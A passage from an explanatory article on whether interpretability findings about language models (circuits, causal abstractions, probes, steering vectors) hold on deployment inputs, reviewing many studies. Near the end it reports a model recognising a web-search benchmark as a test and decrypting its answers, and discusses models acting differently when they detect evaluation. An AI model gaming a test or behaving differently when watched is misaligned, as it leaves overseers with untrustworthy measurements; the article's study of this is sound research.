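Suppose deployment inputs also contain hexagons, coded as 30. For a triangle and a square followed by a triangle and a hexagon, p = 1, q = 29 and s = 1. The network outputs False, but the correct answer is True because neither pair matches. The high-level model discards the size of the differences, which was harmless as long as no difference was more than 19 times another. The table shows the accuracy for swaps of p if the four shapes in each input are drawn independently and the three shapes other than hexagons are equally common.

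| Inputs used for the swaps | Interchange intervention accuracy |
|---|---|
| No hexagons | 100% |
| 1% of shapes are hexagons | 98.3% |
| 25% of shapes are hexagons | 81.3% |
| Only (triangle, square, triangle, hexagon) | 0% |

Every row uses the same network and the same high-level model. The failures that remain at 98.3% all come from one kind of input, though a researcher who saw that figure might attribute them to noise. An attacker could send only that kind of input.

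Looking for inputs on which the high-level model fails is therefore more useful than improving the average. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes a way to divide inputs into groups on which the high-level model is fully faithful. In the example, inputs without hexagons form such a group, and a developer can check whether deployment stays within it. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) instead assigns different inputs to different high-level models. It measures the strength of the combined explanation by the share of inputs assigned to a model with some internal structure. Covering fewer inputs can make an explanation more faithful, but the reader can see how many it covers.

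A check can also measure the largest mismatch between the simplified account and the network instead of the average. Geiger and colleagues mention a definition of this kind by Beckers and colleagues, under which good matches elsewhere can't offset a single failure. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) goes further and uses network verification methods to prove that a circuit agrees with the full model throughout a continuous region of inputs, including inputs nobody has run.

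### Several explanations for the same tests

If base and source are the same input, a swap changes nothing, so the test only compares ordinary outputs and is much weaker. Geiger and colleagues simplify the three-neuron network from the first section to a model with one true-or-false variable. The variable records whether x₁ is at least as large as x₂ and determines which of the two numbers the model outputs. They present this model as an abstraction of the network, and it gives the right output for every pair of positive numbers.

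But it fails when we swap values between inputs. Copying Y₁ and Y₂ from a run on (5, 3) into a run on (3, 5) should make the network output the first number, 3. The output is still ½(2 + 0 + 8) = 5, because the network adds half the gap between the numbers to half their sum instead of selecting one of them, and the gap is 2 in both runs. A high-level model with one variable for the gap and another for the sum matches the network on every swap between pairs of positive numbers.

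Even this model has alternatives that pass all the same tests. One of them replaces the sum with its absolute value, which makes no difference for positive numbers. For (−5, −3), the model with the sum predicts −3 and the model with the absolute value predicts 5. The network outputs 1, so both are wrong. This single run on a negative pair reveals errors that no number of extra swaps between positive pairs would reveal.

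*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example for circuits. A network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, into two neurons, A and B, and outputs 1 if either neuron is 1. A circuit with only A or only B reproduces the output for every input, and the two are the same size, so choosing the smallest circuit doesn't settle which is right. Setting A to 1 when X is 0 changes the output to 1, which couldn't happen if only B mattered. The same intervention on B rules out the circuit with only A. Both interventions are informative only when X is 0, so if such inputs are rare in the tests, the evidence against the incomplete circuits is weak.

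Trained networks can have far more explanations than this. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to search exhaustively, and they found 85 circuits that reproduced the behaviour perfectly, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each. They also started from two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to align them with the neurons at 100% interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

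The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity, but still left more than one.

Méloux and colleagues consider the view that an explanation doesn't need to be unique if it is good enough for prediction and control. This seems right for predicting the output of XOR, because there are only four inputs, apart from some added noise, and all the perfect circuits agree on them. Uniqueness matters more to someone who wants to disable the behaviour, because the explanations locate the computation in different neurons. With language models, even prediction is a problem, because the tests cover a tiny fraction of possible inputs and explanations that agree on those may disagree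 on the rest.

There is evidence of the same problem in language models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with little overlap can be equally faithful to one task. The number of possible circuits grows so quickly with model size that some different sets of connections must add up to nearly the same output. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in pretrained models from three families. Alternative groups were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. A test set of only questions the model answers confidently may therefore understate how many alternatives a circuit would have in deployment.

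Researchers disagree about whether different circuits amount to different mechanisms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) varied the statistics of the inputs while keeping the task fixed, and found that circuits with different structures carried out the same computation. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices in the analysis and found circuits that were not functionally interchangeable. Both results can be true, since the first study changed the inputs and the second changed the analysis. For deployment, whether the circuits make the same predictions on new inputs matters more than how many connections they share.

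### Alignment maps that can fit anything

Networks often spread information over many neurons, so a high-level variable may not match any fixed group of them. In that case, researchers use distributed alignment search. They transform a layer's activations into new coordinates, swap some of the coordinates between two inputs, and transform the result back. They train the transformation to make the network's outputs after swaps match those of the high-level model. They usually allow only rotations and similar linear maps, because they assume that networks encode concepts as directions.

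Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without some such restriction the test can't show which algorithm a network uses. If the map can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task can be perfectly aligned with any network that solves it, under fairly mild assumptions. The main ones are that different inputs always produce different activations and that every layer can produce every possible output. The map can then recover the full input from the activations and, after a swap, set them to whatever values make the network give the answer the algorithm requires. The computation that the researcher attributes to the network can therefore happen in the map.

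Sutter and colleagues trained flexible maps to align language models with an algorithm for indirect object identification. The maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy even when the models had random, untrained weights and couldn't do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their score roughly followed the model's own performance as the model trained. This is some support for preferring linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't turn that intuition into a formal argument.

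The flexible maps did well on held-out sentences but failed when the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in training, so an ordinary split into training and test data would not have exposed the problem. Sutter and colleagues conclude that generalization should play a crucial role in causal abstraction, and Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, likewise connect the question of what a system computes to generalization and prediction. If an alignment is meant to hold in deployment, researchers should keep whole kinds of input out of training, such as all the prompts with certain names or in a certain format. They can also repeat the search on an untrained copy of the network. If the untrained copy scores just as high, the original score isn't evidence about what the trained network learned.

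### An early warning about simplified models

Researchers had already seen simplified versions of a network fail on new inputs. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained two-layer transformers on nested brackets of 20 types. They simplified the vectors that determine where a layer attends by keeping only the dimensions along which these vectors varied most over 1,000 training strings. When they kept four of the 32 dimensions, the simplified models made nearly the same predictions as the originals on familiar bracket structures. On unfamiliar structures, the originals were still almost always right, but the simplified models often gave different answers.

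Simplifying the model could also make the original look more reliable than it was. Forcing the second layer to attend to a single position was a faithful simplification until brackets were nested more deeply than in training. On those inputs, the simplified model was slightly more accurate than the original.

Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in four-layer models that they trained on Java code and tested on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gap was largest for precise operations such as closing a bracket or repeating an earlier name. For one attention head, the simplified model made the same prediction as the original for 75% of repeated words in Java, but for as few as 61% in the other languages. They found no clear gap for Java code with deeper nesting. A simplification based on familiar data may remove a feature that varies little in that data but is essential for new data.

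### Two rules for the same brackets

Friedman and colleagues compared whole models with simplified copies, while Li and colleagues' bracket study, introduced in the first section, followed individual attention heads from familiar to new inputs. The study's 270 models, 90 each with one, two and three layers, varied in random seed and training settings. Counting brackets and checking their nesting gave the same labels on the training data, because every string labelled true was properly nested, such as (()), and every string labelled false had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The new strings had equal numbers of each bracket but in an improper order, such as )(, so a model that counted would label them true and one that checked nesting would label them false.

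Li and colleagues looked for signs of the nesting rule in what each head attended to at the end of familiar strings. A string violates the rule wherever more brackets have closed than opened. They called a head hierarchical if its attention separated violations from other positions in at least 80% of the strings that contained both. There were two main types:

- Violation-detecting heads attended to the violations.
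- Sign-matching heads attended to the violations if the whole string had too many closing brackets, and to the other positions if it didn't.

Among two- and three-layer models, 96% of those with a hierarchical head labeled most of the new strings by the nesting rule. But only 68% of the models that followed the rule had such a head.

To test for causation, Li and colleagues made every head attend equally to all earlier positions, which removed the attention patterns but left the rest of the model intact. Accuracy under the nesting rule fell in models whose heads detected violations on the new strings and rose in models whose heads were sign-matching on those strings. The sign-matching heads had therefore been lowering accuracy under the rule that their presence predicted.

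A researcher with only familiar strings could not have found the suppressing effect, which appeared only when Li and colleagues grouped heads by their behaviour on new strings. When they grouped heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, ablating either type tended to lower accuracy on new strings. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings changed role on the new ones and consistently attended to violations.

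The ablation lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but it often changed accuracy on new strings substantially. The correlation between the two effects across models was just 0.24, so a model that barely changed on familiar strings could still depend heavily on its attention patterns for new ones.

Some models followed neither rule on the new strings. Eighteen of the 30 one-layer models trained without weight decay, a penalty on large weights, labelled a new string true if it began with an opening bracket. They can't have relied on this rule for familiar strings, because it gets half of the false ones wrong and the models were at least 99% accurate. Many other one-layer models seemed to use the rule for a time early in training. Li and colleagues suggest that it survived as a vestigial circuit, a leftover mechanism that the trained model suppresses on familiar data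 but not on new data. No one-layer model trained with weight decay ended up using the rule, which fits this explanation, but Li and colleagues did not isolate the circuit.

### Backup parts and null results

As the bracket models show, an ablation that changes nothing in the tests is weak evidence that a component doesn't matter, though people often rely on it. Li and colleagues propose that models contain redundant backup circuits that compensate for an ablation on familiar data but become unreliable on new data.

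The network with two copies of X shows how this could happen. Removing A never changes the output, because B still holds the same value. Suppose instead that B copies X only for the kinds of input in the tests and is 0 for all others. Removing A still has no effect in the tests, but for other inputs it changes the output from 1 to 0 whenever X is 1. The null result was correct for the tests, but it would be a mistake to conclude from it that A is unimportant.

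Researchers have found such compensation in language models for several years. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when one attention layer was removed, another increased its contribution. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured the effect across a million tokens of ordinary training text and found it widespread but incomplete. Nobody ablates a model in normal use, but *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites a possible reason why backups still develop. When data has a hierarchical structure, training tends to spread predictive power over several components, so others can compensate for the loss of one.

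*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) instead attributes some of the apparent repair to opposition between heads that is already present in the intact model. Certain heads push against the answer that others support, and their opposition depends on those other heads. Removing a supporting head therefore weakens the opposition too, and the output changes less than expected. If this is right, the size of the apparent repair depends on the balance between the heads for each input, and researchers have no reason to assume that this balance is the same in deployment.

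Under either account, a null result is more informative if the researcher also removes likely backups or repeats the ablation on a sample of deployment inputs. A large effect is better evidence that a component matters, but only for the inputs where the effect appeared. The component's role can change on other inputs, as it did for the sign-matching heads.

### Prediction without a causal explanation

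Li and colleagues draw the more radical conclusion that an interpretation should be judged by whether it predicts behaviour on unseen inputs, even if it doesn't identify the cause. Other sciences rely on correlations in this way. Geneticists, for example, have linked red hair to differences in how well painkillers work without altering a gene. Interventions can also mislead, because changing one part of a complex system may disturb others.

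A second experiment supports their case. Li and colleagues studied 79 language models that turned English statements into questions. The training data fit both a rule based on word order and a rule based on grammatical structure. Heads that attended to the main auxiliary verb predicted which models would use the structural rule on new sentences. But ablating those heads changed accuracy by less than one percentage point on average, so the models didn't seem to need them.

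From the causal point of view, this isn't enough. Geiger and colleagues want explanations to capture what makes a difference to a model's behaviour, and warn against "just-so" stories with no connection to its internal workings. Knowing the causes matters most to people who want to change a model. A developer who strengthened sign-matching attention to make a model follow the nesting rule would probably make it follow the rule less. Causes can also help with prediction. Huang and colleagues found that causal features predicted errors on new inputs better than non-causal ones did.

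Forecasting from correlations also has a practical problem. Li and colleagues could tell which attention patterns were informative because they knew how all their models behaved on the new data. They did test the forecasts on models held out from the analysis. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen model that follows the nesting rule ranks above one that doesn't, where 0.5 is chance.

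| Information used for the forecast | Random held-out models | Models with training settings not seen before |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model has a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics of its attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Its depth, width and weight decay alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

For random held-out models, knowing the training settings was more useful than looking inside the model. The internal patterns were more useful when the settings were new, but they also became less accurate. A correlation found across the models in a study may also not hold for the model a developer wants to deploy.

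The developer of a large language model does not have 270 similar models whose behaviour in deployment is already known, and usually has no short list of rules that the model might follow. The developer could train small models on similar data, but Li and colleagues caution that in larger models random variation has less influence and single heads play a less distinct role, so a pattern that separates small models may not be informative about a large one.

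## How circuits, probes and steering vectors have fared on new inputs

A developer with only one model to study still needs to forecast which of its answers will be right on prompts unlike those in the tests. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict, prompt by prompt, whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would still answer correctly after the prompts changed, using mechanisms that researchers had identified on ordinary prompts.

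### Five tasks and ten shifts

The table gives the model's accuracy before and after each change.

| Task | What the model has to do | Changes to the prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | Output the name that appears only once | Names of Chinese poets (98% → 83%); rephrased as a question about a story (98% → 71%) |
| PriceTag | Say whether a price lies between two bounds | Another currency symbol (96% → 91%); typos (96% → 80%) |
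| RAVEL | Name the country a city is in | Template in another language (90% → 86%); worked examples all from one country (90% → 78%) |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice exam questions | Options labelled Alfa, Bravo and so on (65% → 60%); an extra option that reads "The correct answer is A" (65% → 55%) |
| UnlearnHP | Follow an instruction to feign ignorance of Harry Potter | Longer passages (97% → 96%); rephrased request (97% → 92%) |

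Huang and colleagues chose input changes that did not alter the nature of the task but made the model less accurate. The weights stayed fixed, so in a selection diagram the selection node S points only at the input. The changes could break the assumption that a short summary of the input, here the value of one or two causal variables, is enough to determine the answer.

### Counterfactual simulation

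Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, checks that assumption separately for each new prompt. In the name task, the causal variable V records whether the name that appears only once came first or second. The method works as follows:

1. Collect ordinary prompts that the model answers correctly (the verified set), and use distributed alignment search to find the part of the activations that holds V.
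2. Run the model on the new prompt and record that part of its activations.
3. Run a verified prompt, but replace its V with the recorded one and leave everything else unchanged.
4. Check whether the output is the one that the high-level model predicts for this combination.
5. Repeat with other verified prompts and average the results.

Suppose the new prompt is "Li Bai and Du Fu were working at the school. Du Fu decided to give a book to". The right answer is Li Bai, the first name, so V should be "first". In a verified prompt where Anna and Tom are at a café and Anna gives somebody a cup, the model normally answers "Tom". If V is replaced with its value from the new prompt, the model should answer "Anna". If the output matches V in 19 of 20 verified prompts, the new prompt scores 0.95. The model is more likely to give a wrong answer to a prompt that scores 0.40.

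Write B for the background variables, which here means everything in the activations at that point apart from V. The score estimates

P(Y | V) = Σ_B P(Y | V, B) P(B | V) = E_B[P(Y | V, B)].

The last step holds because V comes from the new prompt and B comes from verified prompts chosen separately, so V and B are independent. The average is therefore over backgrounds from the tests. It shows whether V from the new prompt is enough to produce the answer when the background is familiar, but it doesn't estimate how the model behaves across P*.

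In principle, the method can give a wrong answer a high score. A model might clearly represent the wrong country for a city and then name that country. When researchers don't know the right answer, they must infer the intended value of V from the model's own answer, so in this case every swap will succeed. The method can therefore catch a mistake only if the model represents V unclearly or doesn't use it.

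### How well it predicted errors

Huang and colleagues compared the method with two common alternatives. One is a confidence score, based on the probability that the model gave its own words. The other is a correctness probe, a classifier trained on activations from right and wrong answers. They measured success by AUC-ROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. The table shows seven of the ten settings.

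| Change to the prompts | Best of four confidence scores | Probe on the last token of the prompt | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, currency symbol | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Names, Chinese poets | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| RAVEL, template language | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| RAVEL, examples from one country | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| MMLU, misleading option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
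| UnlearnHP, longer passages | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |
| UnlearnHP, rephrased request | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten settings and improved the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. The probe scored 0.955 on familiar PriceTag prompts, but only 0.627 when the currency symbol was changed. On the name task, its score fell from 0.822 to 0.444, worse than guessing, when the task was rewritten as a question about a story.

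A series of tests on RAVEL shows the same contrast as the shift grows. The model saw two worked examples, both from one country, before a question about a city in another country. Its accuracy ranged from 89% when the examples came from Vietnam to 72% when they came from Suriname. Between these two cases, a simple confidence score fell from 0.903 to 0.693, while counterfactual simulation barely changed (0.932 and 0.931).

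Counterfactual simulation did less well where researchers knew less about the mechanism. For MMLU, the high-level model covers only how the language model selects an option, not subjects such as law or algebra. Even on familiar questions, counterfactual simulation scored 0.785, while the confidence score reached 0.810. The confidence score was also clearly better for longer Harry Potter passages. For the rephrased request, the two methods differed by no more than the variation across repeated runs.

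The results also depended on how the researchers read the answer. For the new currency symbol, counterfactual simulation got 0.624, no better than confidence, when they scored only the opening tokens of the reply. It got 0.856 when they extracted the yes or no, which may not exist for an open-ended request.

Representations with higher interchange intervention accuracy generally predicted the model's errors better on familiar prompts, but some early-layer representations predicted errors poorly despite near-perfect accuracy. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these representations easily whether or not its final answer is right.

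A developer would also have to allow for how rare errors are in deployment, because each test set contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Suppose a threshold flags 85% of wrong answers and 15% of right ones. In a balanced set, 85% of the flagged answers are wrong. If only 4% of the answers in deployment are wrong, that share falls to 0.034 / (0.034 + 0.144), or about 19%.

### Circuits found on common and rare words

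Proposing a circuit involves many more claims than proposing a single causal variable, one for each connection included or left out. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* studied what happens to circuits when only the frequency of the words changes. In its copying task, the model read a random series of words, then saw the first few again and had to continue with the word that had followed them the first time. The words' meanings are irrelevant, so the same rule works for any vocabulary.

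The researchers used five Pythia models, open language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They searched each model for circuits three times on each of five word sets (four frequency bands and a mixed control), which gave 75 circuits. They then tested circuits found on rarer words on more common ones, and vice versa. The table gives the circuit's accuracy with everything outside it ablated.

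| Model | Found on rarer words, run on commoner | Found on commoner words, run on rarer |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 43.1% | 29.3% |
| Pythia-160m | 91.8% | 86.1% |
| Pythia-410m | 96.5% | 91.7% |
| Pythia-1b | 92.5% | 83.4% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 92.1% | 71.7% |

The four larger models, when intact, got at least 92.9% right in every word-frequency band. So the largest model's drop to 71.7% with everything outside the circuit ablated is a failure of the circuit, and a developer who had tested the circuit only on common words would not have expected it. The likely reason is circuit size, since circuits found on rarer words were larger and contained most of the connections in the others. In a smaller study of subject-verb agreement, circuits found on rarer words were not systematically larger, and the direction of the difference reversed in four of the five models.

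### Whether a changed circuit means a changed mechanism

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested whether differences like these mean that the model handles rare words in a distinct way, and found no reliable evidence that it does.

Repeating the search on the same band changed the circuit almost as much as switching bands did. In Pythia-1.4b, two circuits from the same band had an average overlap of 0.385, and two from different bands 0.366, so most of the disagreement between circuits came from the search.

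The researchers then started from the connections found in all five bands of words and added those found in only one band. If the extra connections served rare words specifically, adding them should help mainly on those words. In Pythia-1.4b, adding them improved results on the other bands 97% as much as on the band where they were found. The lowest figure, for Pythia-70m, was 81%. Swapping internal values between runs on different bands also worked, which suggests that the model represents the relevant information in the same form for both.

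To check that their tests could detect a difference if one existed, the researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In six of these models, direct ablations confirmed that the two rules used different components, and the tests detected the difference. The negative result for word frequency still applies only to simple tasks, and it does not rule out that the model treats rare words differently at particular positions or in features within a component.

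Circuits with similar components can also work differently. In the indirect-object example from the first section, GPT-2 Small reused many of the same components on prompts that the published algorithm couldn't handle. How much two lists of components overlap is therefore weak evidence of whether the mechanism is the same. Running each circuit on the other's inputs or swapping values between them is more informative.

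A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on how researchers run it. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, including those the search rejected. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, this practice raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A circuit tested this way may seem to work on new inputs because it includes so much of the rest of the model.

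### Addition with longer numbers

Length seems to matter more than word frequency. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, gave Gemma-2-2b sums of two numbers with one to eight digits each, for 64 combinations of lengths. For each combination, Sun measured the average effect of ablating each connection and ranked all the connections by importance, which avoids having to decide which ones are in the circuit.

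Sun linked combinations whose rankings correlated at 0.6 or above, and they formed roughly five families. Sums with a longer first number were in a different family from sums with a longer second number. A procedure that really added the numbers could ignore their order, but Gemma's accuracy sometimes changed by more than 20% when the lengths were reversed. The numbers' lengths and order are therefore candidate effect modifiers, and a circuit found on sums like 48,213 + 7 may not account for 7 + 48,213.

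Sun describes circuit stability, meaning similar rankings across parts of a task, as a way to predict generalization. The addition study supports the weaker claim that rankings and accuracy change together, because Sun measured both on the same 64 combinations. It doesn't establish that rankings from short sums can predict accuracy on untested longer sums. The number of families also depends on the threshold, with only one at 0.4.

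### Side effects on other tasks

An ablation meant to change one behaviour may also damage tasks that come up in deployment but were left out of testing. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* measured this effect for six tasks in five language models. It built each task's circuit from the parts that recurred in at least half of 1,000 examples, then ablated the circuit on 200 held-out examples. The table gives results from one of the paper's two search methods.

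| Parts in the circuit | Median share of one example's circuit that the task's circuit covers | Extra loss of accuracy from ablating a task's own circuit instead of another task's |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole layers of neurons | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Individual neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

Circuits made of large components describe how a model handles most examples of a task, but removing one task's circuit hurts performance on other tasks about as much as on its own. A developer who removed a circuit and tested only the target behaviour would see the intended effect and miss the harm to other tasks. Reweighting the test results to match deployment wouldn't reveal that harm, because the tests include no inputs from those other tasks.

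Circuits made of neurons are more selective. But few of the neurons that matter for one example matter for most others, so a list of neurons compiled from test prompts may omit much of what the model uses on a new prompt. Features from a sparse autoencoder had nearly the same weakness in the one model where the researchers tried them.

The choice of search method affected the resulting circuit even more than the choice of task did. Two methods applied to the same task produced component circuits with an overlap of 0.23, while one of those methods produced circuits for two different tasks with an overlap of 0.56.

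### Probes under ordinary shifts

Unlike an intervention, a probe depends on a stable relation between an activation h and a label such as "harmful". This relation, P(label | h), can change even if the network does not. If most prompts that mention explosives in the training data are harmful, the probe may learn to detect the topic rather than harm. It will then flag harmless posts on a forum for mining engineers.

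Many probes do work on data unlike their training data. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on synthetic conversations to recognise exchanges that could lead to significant harm. On real conversations from several other sources, the mean AUC-ROC was above 0.91, comparable to that of medium-sized language models used as monitors. A correlation may well hold on new data, but success on familiar data can't establish that it will, as the PriceTag probe showed.

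Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that existing probe designs generalized poorly from short inputs to long ones. This can happen, for example, when a probe scores each token and averages the scores. If 50 harmful tokens score 1 and all others score 0, the average is 0.5 in a prompt of 100 tokens but 0.005 in one of 10,000, so a threshold chosen on short prompts would miss the long one. Kramár and colleagues developed designs that handled long inputs better, but concluded that broad generalization also required varied training data.

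The evidence so far suggests that sparse autoencoders do not make probes more robust. Researchers had hoped they would, because a feature that stands for one concept should mean the same thing everywhere. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that ordinary probes for harmful intent worked almost perfectly, including on new kinds of prompts. Probes restricted to about 20 autoencoder features fit the familiar data well but did distinctly worse on the new kinds. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared the two approaches under four difficult conditions, including a shift in the inputs. Autoencoder features did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement.

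### Reading activations to predict the effect of an edit

People also use interpretability tools to explain single episodes, such as why a model made a particular coding mistake. Such an explanation implies a prediction about how the model would respond to a slightly different prompt. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested such predictions on a large scale in *Would This Change Your Answer?*. Their automated system looked for unexpected behaviour in a model's replies, edited the prompt, and sampled 30 new replies to see whether the behaviour became more or less common.

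A second model, Claude Opus 4.8 in the main experiments, then read the original transcript and estimated whether a given edit would change the behaviour. In some runs it could also query a tool that read the first model's activations, either a sparse autoencoder or one of two tools that describe activations in words. None of the three tools made the predictions better than reading the transcript alone, and this held for two target models and three families of predictor.

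The tools usually detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, which were already visible in the transcript, but they almost never indicated that one caused the other. This helps reconcile the result with the success of counterfactual simulation. Huang and colleagues began with a mechanism that researchers had tested by intervention, and they intervened again for each new prompt. The tools in the later study only read activations, which gives only evidence of association, the lowest rung of Pearl's ladder of causation.

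Karvonen and colleagues chose these tools because each had helped in earlier exercises in auditing specially fine-tuned models, but that benefit did not transfer to naturally occurring behaviour. Most of the behaviours were fairly simple, however, and they think the tools may be more useful for sophisticated ones, such as code written to deceive a grader. They advise treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive until someone tests them by intervention.

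### Steering vectors

If the weights and sampling method stay the same, a frozen steering vector's average effect can change only because the prompts change. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin et al., 2024) found that the effect varied greatly even among prompts of the same kind. For some behaviours, steering had the opposite of its intended effect on a large share of prompts.

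Part of the variation came from irrelevant features of the test, such as which letter labelled the target answer in a multiple-choice question. A researcher could standardize over the letters, but a free-form request has no answer letters, so the overlap condition fails. When Tan and colleagues reworded the surrounding prompt, the vectors often still worked, but for several behaviours they did not, even though a developer might reasonably make the same changes.

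Later work suggests that developers can look for signs of an unreliable steering vector before deployment. Researchers commonly make a steering vector by taking pairs of prompts with and without a behaviour, subtracting one set of activations from the other, and averaging the differences. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that steering worked better when these differences pointed in similar directions. For example, if two pairs have differences of (3, 1) and (3, −1), the average is (3, 0), which has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with each. If the differences are (3, 1) and (−1, 3), the average is (1, 2), which represents neither pair well because its cosine similarity with each is only 0.71.

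Braun and colleagues also built vectors from seven types of prompt. Vectors of every type had the intended effect on average but often had the opposite effect on individual prompts. The average effect may therefore keep its sign on a similar mix of prompts, but the effect on any one user's request remains hard to predict. Consistent differences across the training prompts also can't guarantee that a vector will work in deployment, because they describe only those prompts.

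### A failure found through the mechanism

The effects of an intervention are easier to predict when we know what a direction represents and which later parts of the model use it. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed example, explaining how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines. Text in emails and source code often has a fixed line width. To continue such text, the model has to determine when the next word won't fit, using only a sequence of tokens.

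According to this account, the model proceeds in three stages:

- It adds up the lengths of the tokens to estimate how many characters the current line already contains.
- Certain attention heads compare this count with the width of earlier lines and respond when little room is left.
- Later parts combine the remaining room with the length of the word the model is about to write, and favour a line break if the word is too long.

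In one prompt the limit is 50 characters and the line already has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten characters with its full stop, and only eight remain, so the model starts a new line. If the account is right, the model should not break the line when its count is changed to 40 or less. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the count with other values by changing only six dimensions of the activations in early layers, and this changed whether the model broke the line. Ablating the same dimensions had a large effect on the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break.

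Gurnee and colleagues developed the account mainly on ordinary prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters. The model adapted to every width, usually by the third line, so more tests of this kind would have made its counting look reliable. But according to the account, the comparison depends on particular heads attending to the right place, which makes it vulnerable. The researchers found character sequences, which they call visual illusions, that divert this attention and disrupt the model's estimate of its position in the line.

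Here the explanation still held on unusual inputs where the model's usual behaviour broke down. This is better evidence for a mechanism than another success on similar prose, because a developer without the explanation would have had little reason to try those sequences. The task was also unusually well suited to this kind of analysis. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the representations were so clear because models do this task so well. They could trace the geometry because they already knew which quantities to look for, and they expect the approach to be much harder for concepts that nobody knows how to quantify as easily as a character count.

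## When the model can tell a test from real use

Test prompts can differ from real requests in wording, length and topic, and they can also look like tests. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to detect that it is being tested, and the term doesn't imply consciousness. Sometimes the model says outright that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes runs of a web-search benchmark in which the model recognised the test and decrypted the benchmark's answers. In other cases the model writes nothing about tests, but researchers find activations that distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones.

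### The cue as an effect modifier

The cues that reveal a test, such as exam-style formatting, an implausible story or a suspiciously convenient chance to misbehave, are part of the input. If the weights are fixed, the effect on any given full input is the same in deployment, so the problem arises only when researchers average over inputs.

Let c be 1 if an input looks like a test and 0 if it doesn't, and let D(c) be the average effect on inputs of each kind. Standardization then gives the average effect in deployment:

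D* = D(1) P*(c = 1) + D(0) P*(c = 0).

Suppose a steering vector raises the refusal rate by only 10 points on prompts that look like tests, because the model already refuses most of them. If 5% of deployment prompts look like tests, then D* = 0.005 + 0.95 × D(0). When every test prompt has c = 1, the tests provide no information about D(0), which has a weight of 95% in D*. Overlap fails because prompts with c = 0 occur in deployment but never in the tests, and reweighting the test data cannot fix this.

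Comparing runs with and without the intervention correctly measures its effect on inputs that look like tests. It doesn't show whether the effect holds in real use, because both runs contain the test cue.

### Reactive arrangements and the Hawthorne effect

Campbell and Stanley listed this problem as one of their four threats to external validity and called it "reactive arrangements". People who know they are in an experiment may respond to a treatment differently from people who meet it in ordinary life. The problem is more widely known as the Hawthorne effect, after studies in the 1920s and 1930s at a Western Electric factory near Chicago. In the usual account, the workers' output rose whether the researchers made the lights brighter or dimmer, because the workers were responding to the attention. Economists who later reanalysed the surviving lighting data found little support for that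 account.

Drug trials often use blinding, which hides from patients and doctors who is receiving the drug. This keeps expectations equal between the two groups, but the patients still know that they are in a trial. Comparing two runs of a network on one test prompt has the same limitation, because the network may recognize the test in both runs. Unobtrusive measurement goes further than blinding by taking outcomes from records that exist anyway, such as hospital admissions. In a field trial, people receive the treatment in its ordinary setting, sometimes without knowing that anyone is studying them.

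The equivalent of a field trial for a network is to run the intervention on real conversations. Interpretability researchers can also suppress the model's internal representation of being tested, which researchers who run field trials can't do with their subjects.

### How easily models recognise tests

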